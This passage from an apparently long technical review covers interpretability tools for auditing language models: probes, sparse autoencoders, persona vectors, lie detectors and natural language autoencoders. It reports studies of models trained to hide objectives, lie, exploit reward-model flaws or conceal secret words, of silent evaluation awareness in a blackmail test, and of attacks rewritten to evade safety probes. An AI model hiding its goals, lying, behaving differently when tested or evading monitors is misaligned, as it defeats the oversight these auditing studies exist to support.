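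The hypothesis was that a classifier using only a few latents would ignore irrelevant cues and so be more accurate on the new prompts. Instead, an ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect both on prompts like those in training and on the new ones, while the best single latent did worse. Classifiers that used five or more latents were also nearly perfect on the familiar prompts, but they lost more accuracy than the linear probe on the new ones.

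*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE probes with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression, on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. The main tests used Gemma 2 9B. Each SAE probe was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes.

For each task, the researchers chose the method that did best on validation data, first from the ordinary methods alone and then from a set that also included SAE probes. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 tasks, but average test performance was slightly lower than when they chose from the ordinary methods alone. SAE probes also gave no benefit on average when examples were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong.

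The result depended on how strong the competing methods were. Most of the tests used only the last token of each prompt. When the SAE probes could use the highest value of each latent anywhere in the prompt, they seemed to improve greatly, until the ordinary methods could use the whole prompt too:

| Tokens available to SAE probes | Tokens available to ordinary methods | Tasks on which SAE probes won |
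|---|---|---|
| Last | Last | 2.2% |
| All | Last | 19.6% |
| Last or all | Last or all | 8.7% |

A latent can be narrower than the concept it seems to match. In one case, a latent for "living room" recognised English sentences containing the phrase with an AUC of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

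Samuel Marks, the first author of the study of the model with a hidden objective, objected to judging SAEs by such tests. In an online reply to the DeepMind team, he argued that even an SAE that decomposed activations perfectly might not produce better classifiers. In his view, the tests measure whether a classifier generalises better if it depends on only a few understandable concepts. He thought it would be fairer to let people read the latents' labels and exclude latents for irrelevant cues. A member of the team replied that detecting harmful intent matters in practice, and that such a large gap suggested the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

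Marks is right that these comparisons don't measure completeness. Training a probe on the SAE's reconstruction is a more direct test. When the DeepMind team did this, the probe was generally only slightly worse than one trained on the original activations. The reconstruction therefore kept most of the information about harmful intent, so a dense signal lost in the reconstruction error can't explain much of the gap. The information was probably spread over many latents, which would still be a problem for an auditor who reads them one at a time.

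The SAEs did help check the data. One of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. It separated the two sets because only the harmless one contained questions. The team removed this cue and others before the comparison, which probably helped the ordinary probe as well. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar cue in a task of telling human from AI writing, where the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. They could also find this cue without an SAE, by running an ordinary probe on millions of tokens and looking at where it scored highest.

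### Reading what a model was fine-tuned on

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* tested the average activation difference on 33 finetuned models. Twenty were trained on false facts, six on harmful advice, six to hide a secret word, and one on lists of numbers that gave it a preference for cats. Minder and colleagues computed the difference in each model's middle layer, at each of the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts.

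They interpreted the vectors in two main ways. They inserted a vector into a prompt that makes the model repeat words, and looked at which words it produced. They also added the vector to every token while the model answered an ordinary request. With the vector added, a model trained on risky financial advice wrote about high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

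An automated investigator based on GPT-5 received these results and could ask the models before and after fine-tuning five questions. It identified the general subject of the training in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for an investigator that could ask 50 questions but had no activation differences. Without asking questions, it still identified the subject in 82% of cases. It was less accurate on details, scoring at least four out of five for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the investigator without activation differences.

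Minder and colleagues also tested whether the models use these vectors by replacing the fine-tuned model's component along each vector with the original model's. All three models they tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning text, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. This suggests overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time, so a topic that should be rare becomes a dense signal.

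This is a problem for research that uses narrowly trained models as stand-ins for models with real hidden behaviour. Minder and colleagues could still read the trace when they compared the fine-tuned model with the version from before any chat training, although that difference also includes everything the model learned from chat training. Adding one unrelated document for every ten training documents weakened the trace considerably, and with equal amounts the investigator could no longer reliably identify the subject. A tool that succeeds on a narrowly trained model may therefore fail on one that acquired the same behaviour during broad training. Mixing in other text can also weaken the belief or behaviour that researchers are trying to plant, an effect that was clearest in Llama 3.2 1B.

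### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a difference of means for a character trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that researchers can extract one automatically from a description of the trait, by contrasting two groups of responses. They can then use it to monitor or change the trait.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to a chatbot's whole character. They had three models play 275 roles, such as a ghost, a bard and a consultant, and averaged the activations over each role's replies. They then subtracted the average across roles from the model's usual activation to get a direction that measures how close the model is to its normal assistant character. A model always writes as some character, so its position along this direction is meaningful throughout every reply.

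In simulated conversations, the models stayed close to their usual character when discussing coding and writing, but drifted away from it when users were distressed or pressed them about their own nature. The further a model was from the assistant end of the direction, the more often it complied with harmful requests in the next turn, with correlations of 0.39–0.52. But distance along the direction doesn't identify which character the model has drifted towards. The angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon gave more harmful replies.

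Lu and colleagues then prevented the drift by setting a minimum $\tau$ for the component along the axis. If $\mathbf{v}$ is a unit vector along it, they replaced each activation $\mathbf{h}$ with

$$\mathbf{h} - \mathbf{v}\,\min(\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{v} - \tau,\ 0).$$

If the minimum is 5, this method raises a component of 3 to 5 and leaves a component of 7 unchanged. Applying it to several layers at once in two of the models cut harmful responses to role-playing jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four tests of ability. Changing activations along a direction can also mislead an investigator. In *AuditBench*, steering towards honesty made models confess to faults they didn't have.

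### Detecting lies

Lie detection is an obvious use for probes in an audit, but the results depend heavily on the kind of lie. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) first tested detectors on 31 models instructed to lie. They then trained 13 models to lie about a hidden belief or behaviour, such as a belief that the user is female. They kept only lies where the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the truth.

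The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Lies on instruction | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the reply, following a design from Apollo Research | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using the probabilities of answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

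A language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but the selection of lies favoured it. The Apollo probe scored poorly partly because its threshold, set on ordinary replies, did not suit these models. Its AUC on the trained lies was 0.75, so it still tended to rank lies above honest replies. Cooney and colleagues also found a threshold error in the code released with the original 2025 study of this probe. Correcting it lowered the share of lies caught at a 1% false-alarm rate from at least 96% to 73.2%.

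A probe can also fail because it has learned something that usually accompanies lying. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, studied replies in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. For Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies in this dataset were denials of knowledge, so checking whether a reply contains such a denial gives an AUC of 0.916. They built persona directions from role-play, including roles that pretend not to know things. But when they kept only replies with identical wording, 78 of them lies and 112 honest, these directions did no better on Llama than random directions could.

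Al Zami and colleagues then put the same scripted denial after questions the model could answer and questions nobody could. They built a direction by subtracting one group's average activations from the other's. The direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of four models, and narrowly on a third. The two groups of questions still differed in topic, so topic could also have been a cue.

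Dense signals can easily become cues of this kind. For example, if the dishonest examples are longer than the honest ones, the difference of means will include the direction for position in the text. Even without such a mistake, one direction may not cover every kind of lie. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the wording of the system prompts used to build them explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. The best single probe raised the AUC by 0.032 over the baseline, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception raised it by 0.108. The larger gain is an upper limit, because the researchers chose those probes after seeing the results.

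### Probes in deployed systems

Probes have had more success at detecting misuse, where companies know what they are looking for and can collect many labelled examples. They also need very little extra compute, because the model has already produced the activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion.

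Cunningham and colleagues built a system that checks exchanges with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%. In about 198,000 attempts to defeat the system, testers found one serious weakness but no jailbreak that worked on all eight target questions.

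In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe research behind probes that Google has deployed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their biggest difficulty was detecting a short harmful request in a very long prompt, the reverse of the difficulty SAEs have with dense signals. A standard linear probe averages its scores over all the tokens, so if the request raises the score by 10 on each of 100 tokens, the average rises by 1 in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but by only 0.001 in a prompt of a million.

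The probes in this table had trained only on shorter prompts:

| Method | Long attacks missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The selected probe is no longer purely linear. It passes each activation through a small neural network, takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest. Kramár and colleagues got the lowest error by using Gemini 2.5 Flash for the 8% of prompts on which this probe was least certain, although the margins of error were wide. When another model rewrote attacks as stories to evade detection, the selected probe missed 42% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%.

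An auditor looking for an unknown behaviour has no labelled examples to train a probe on. A probe for deception won't reveal that a model favours one country's interests if the model does so without lying, and nobody would train a probe for that preference without first suspecting it. An auditor can compute the average activation difference without suspecting a particular behaviour, but may not have a suitable earlier model to compare against, and a broadly trained model may show no clear trace.

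### Whether the model uses the direction

A misuse detector is just as useful if the model itself ignores the direction it reads. An auditor trying to explain a model's behaviour needs to know whether the model uses it. A very accurate probe can point in a different direction from the signal. Suppose the activation is

$$\mathbf{x} = (s + n)\,\mathbf{v} + n\,\mathbf{u},$$

where $s$ is the signal, $n$ is unrelated noise, and $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ are perpendicular unit vectors. The best probe has the direction $\mathbf{v} - \mathbf{u}$, because the noise cancels and the score is exactly $s$. But the model stores the signal along $\mathbf{v}$, and $\mathbf{u}$ carries only noise. Steering along the probe's direction would therefore also change something unrelated. If the noise is the same on average in both groups, the difference of means points along $\mathbf{v}$, which makes it a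 noisier detector but a better direction for steering. This fits the experience of a reader who commented on the DeepMind team's results. In that reader's earlier experiments, probe directions classified well but did not work for steering, while differences of means worked for both.

Even a correctly identified direction may carry information that later layers don't use. The evidence that the model uses it is stronger when researchers change the component along that direction and the behaviour changes as expected, as with the assistant axis. Researchers also need to test similar changes in other directions, since any large enough change can disrupt a model. In the fine-tuning experiments, Minder and colleagues made this comparison using differences between randomly chosen activations. Replacing the component along those directions generally had little effect, except in Gemma 3 1B, where it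 was also disruptive.

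## Describing whole activations in words

A probe can read a dense signal, but only if someone thinks to look for it. Several newer methods avoid this limitation by giving a whole activation to a language model, which describes it in ordinary English. These methods have no fixed dictionary and no limit on active latents, so the model receives dense and sparse signals together. But a short description can mention only some of those signals, and training determines which ones.

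### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a natural language autoencoder (NLA) from two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation $\mathbf{h}$ in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description $z$. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and produces a vector $\hat{\mathbf{h}}(z)$. Training reduces the average error

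$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}}(z)\|_2^2,$$

with every activation rescaled to length one.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, while the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning and gets a higher reward when the reconstruction error is smaller. In the versions for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely.

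This objective doesn't require the text to be readable, so the researchers first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text before each activation. They also penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from the style of those summaries. After the training on summaries, the NLAs explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised this to 60–80%.

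### Unspoken awareness of being evaluated

Anthropic used an NLA in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But one of the NLA's descriptions contained the phrase "constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured this more widely by describing the activations at 50 random tokens of each response. They counted a response as aware if a language model found a reference to being tested in any of the 50 descriptions. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations. More than 5% of responses counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test in writing.

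Nobody can directly observe whether the model believes it is being tested, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. It was higher on evaluations than on ordinary use. The measure rose in all six evaluations where they steered the model towards awareness of testing, and fell when they steered it away. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same in each, though several of the differences were small enough that they could be noise.

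Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a signal that tracks whether a prompt looks artificial would change in the same way. The steering result is the hardest of the three to explain this way, because the steering vector came from a prompt stating that the model was being tested. But even that result can't distinguish a belief about the model's own situation from a representation of testing as a topic.

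The results also don't show whether the signal is dense. If each description has only a 1% chance of mentioning a test, 39% of responses will count as aware. On the blackmail test, the NLA measure was lower than the rate at which the model wrote about being tested. Even descriptions of tokens next to such a remark did not mention a test. The model may represent the test only briefly, or the descriptions may leave out a signal that is present throughout the response.

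### A repeat of the hidden-objective audit

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also returned to the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that exploits flaws in reward models, this time with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator. They trained an NLA and an SAE on generic text that excluded the synthetic documents describing the flaws.

With the NLA, the investigator could trace the model's odd habits to its knowledge of flaws in reward models without access to any training data. The SAE did not reliably help in any version of the audit. It revealed latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the reward model flaws.

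Most of the useful descriptions came from the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Marks and colleagues had found two latents for these flaws that were active on more than 90% of such markers, so an NLA can apparently describe a signal that is almost always present at one kind of token.

The comparison favours the NLA in one respect, because its verbaliser began as a copy of the audited model and so already contained information from the synthetic documents. It could have used that information, which the SAE lacked, to complete a hint about chocolate. An auditor could use the same advantage on a real model, but parts of a description may then come from the verbaliser rather than the activation.

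The result also depended on the layer. An NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model produced descriptions that mentioned specific habits but not reward models. When the investigator could search only the pretraining data, which contained the synthetic documents, searching worked well by itself and the NLA added nothing.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers questions about activations instead of describing them freely. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained oracles for four language models. The oracle's prompt contains a question and a placeholder for each activation $\mathbf{v}$. After an early layer, the vector $\mathbf{h}$ at the placeholder becomes

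$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \|\mathbf{h}\|\,\frac{\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{v}\|},$$

so the oracle, like an NLA, receives the activation's direction but not its length.

The training set had about a million examples of three kinds:

1. Questions about a chatbot's instructions, such as what tone it should use, with activations from its conversations.
2. Yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive.
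3. Requests to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the ones that produced the activations. This needs no labels, so researchers can generate as many examples as they like.

The oracle's training used only activations from the original models, but most of the tests used fine-tuned versions. In one test, 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B gave hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. On a version of Llama 3.3 70B that secretly followed encoded instructions, the scores were closer, at 59% and 52%.

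An oracle could succeed by recovering the input text and answering from that. To test for this, Karvonen and colleagues taught models facts about 100 invented people and gave the oracle activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. On open models it answered about 14% of questions correctly, compared with 5% without training, and on Claude 3.5 Haiku it reached 35%. Oracles can therefore extract some information that isn't in the text, though not reliably. They also tend to answer even when uncertain, because they aren't trained to express doubt.

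Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewording of the question changed scores by up to ten percentage points. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes using better conversational training data and activations from several layers and positions to reduce vague and invented answers.

An oracle can answer a question about a dense signal even if a free-form description would never mention that signal. But as with a probe, the auditor has to suspect that the signal exists before asking about it, and a leading question can prompt the oracle to guess.

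### Which dense signals reach the description

Mentioning a signal that never changes would use up words in an NLA's description without reducing the reconstruction error. If every activation contains the same vector $\mathbf{c}$, the reconstructor can learn to add $\mathbf{c}$ whatever the description contains, much as an SAE's decoder bias does.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) demonstrates this pressure in an experiment. The experiment began with a verbaliser that ended every description with a call to destroy Carthage. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence within the first 100 of about 780 training rounds. The sentence matched nothing in the activations, but a sentence about a signal that is the same in every activation would be just as useless to the reconstructor.

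A weak signal that does change has little influence on the reward. If it makes up 1% of the variance and the NLA explains 70%, describing it perfectly raises the score to 71% at most. Using those words to quote the last few tokens might raise the score more. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found some evidence of this in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. Their descriptions became better at revealing the period in which a text was written for the first 100 rounds of training, then worse over the next 400, even though reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that details more useful for reconstruction displaced this information.

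NLAs do better with strong signals that last throughout one text but differ between texts. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In five such conversations, NLA descriptions mentioned that language long before the model used it and rarely mentioned any other foreign language. The descriptions led Anthropic to faulty training data, with prompts translated into English but replies left in the original language.

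Averaging activations over a stretch of text can make a signal that persists throughout it easier to detect. Suppose each activation contains the same component of length 0.1, plus an unrelated part of length 1 that points in a new direction every time. The component makes up 1% of the squared length of one activation, but 39% of the squared length of an average over 64. In practice, neighbouring activations are more alike than this, so the gain is smaller.

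Bazzani and Mossing tested averaging on models that invented a result when a tool was broken. Descriptions were more likely to mention the invented result as the window widened, until the window extended beyond the invented passage. Descriptions mentioned secret words mainly at the start of the assistant's turn, and averaging made those mentions less likely.

Describing the difference between two models' activations makes it easier to find a constant change from fine-tuning. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) did this in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, using NLAs trained only on the original models. They recovered the secret word from most of the models trained to hide one. Recovery worked best at positions before the user's message, so the prompt could not have supplied the word. The verbaliser had never learned these secrets, so it could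 not have supplied the word from memory either.

The same approach did less well on models trained to give harmful advice. An automated investigator scored 2.67 out of 5 with the NLA, 3.18 with an activation oracle, 3.55 with the earlier method of Minder and colleagues, and 1.80 with none of these tools. Nearly all the NLA's descriptions opened with a remark about format, such as "blog-style article tone", while only some mentioned the subject of the harmful advice. The investigator treated these remarks about format as the main finding.

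### Invented claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the claims their NLA for Opus 4.6 made about the text. Zhang and Turner report that 64% of claims about a text's theme were accurate, but only 28% of those about people or other entities and 24% of those about details. Invented details are usually related to the truth. For example, for a text on Korean historical records, the NLA named a source that the text didn't mention.

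In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured the share of claims that the source text contradicted or did not support. They tested the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, retrained others with the same objective, and compared them with a new design, Flow-NLA.

| Model | Released NLA | Retrained NLA | Flow-NLA |
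|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.3% | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4% | – | – |
| Apertus 8B | – | 81.3% | 72.8% |

These rates may include some correct remarks, because a remark about something the model represents but the text doesn't state, such as a suspicion of being tested, would also count as unsupported. Despite their errors, the descriptions carry a lot of information. Given only a description from one of the released NLAs, a language model picked the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time.

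In the retrained NLAs, unsupported claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved. Zhang and Turner also began training an NLA on summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. It eventually explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a normal NLA. Only 0.7% of its claims were plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal NLA, which had scored 21% before reinforcement learning. The NLA trained on false summaries probably reconstructed well partly because even those summaries usually quoted the last token correctly, and that part of a description matters most for reconstruction.

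Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a reconstructor to judge which of two descriptions better fitted an activation. The reconstructor picked the autoencoder's description of that activation over one from another conversation in all 320 comparisons. It picked the original over a copy with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time, which is close enough to 50% to be chance with 35 comparisons. The test also assumes that the original description is true, so in some comparisons both versions of the claim may have been false.

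Flow-NLA addresses one weakness of the objective. A standard reconstructor produces a single vector, so its best guess depends only on the average of the activations that fit the description. Suppose a description gives the strength of a dense signal but not its sign, so the signal is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The average is zero, so the information earns no reward. Flow-NLA's reconstructor instead learns the whole range of activations that fit, by using the description to remove noise from a corrupted activation. Its descriptions were about as informative as those of the retrained NLAs and contained fewer unsupported claims, but 61–73% of their claims were still unsupported.

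Rewarding accuracy directly also helps. Bazzani and Mossing had a language model reward true claims and penalise false ones for the last 50 rounds of training, which made claims about the text substantially more accurate. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) first reconstructs the source text from the activation, then trains the system to prefer more faithful readings. These remedies all involve checking claims against text, so none directly trains an NLA to describe accurately what the model is thinking.

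### Checking a description and checking a latent

Labeling an SAE latent takes work, but researchers can then reuse the label on every text and test it by prediction or steering. The prediction test can't distinguish a label that names the right property from one that names something merely accompanying it.

A description is readable at once, but every new one needs checking. Anyone can compare its claims about the text with the text itself. Claims about the model's reasoning need indirect evidence, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried three kinds:

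- **Repetition.** Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. A dense signal should produce such repetition, but so does stock phrasing. In the experiments with secret words, the NLA often mentioned "book" whichever word the model was hiding, so auditors also need to run the NLA on models without the suspected behaviour.
- **Deletion.** Removing a true claim usually raised the reconstruction error more than removing a false one. The difference was too noisy to settle individual cases, and all the claims tested were about the text.
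- **Editing.** The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a half-written rhyme, rebuilt both versions and steered Opus 4.6 along the difference. This worked about half the time. It shows that the direction affects the rhyme, but a false account of the same direction could pass the same test.

Descriptions also take far more computation to produce. Reading one activation of Gemma 2 2B with an SAE of 16,384 latents takes about 38 million multiplications, while writing 500 tokens with a model of that size takes about a trillion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens. Training takes a lot of computation too. The reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 27B took about 580 GPU-hours, compared with 90 to train an activation oracle for the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, though on newer chips.

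The strongest checks of a description use a separate method, which may be an SAE. In one test, Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer to a sum, 491, although a rigged tool had returned 492. Descriptions of its activations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. Researchers confirmed this by tracing how SAE latents influenced the reply. A latent for numbers ending in 91 was active before the tool call. The same check would fail for a dense signal that the SAE leaves out, and the auditor would have to train a probe for the property in the description or steer along a direction found without the SAE.
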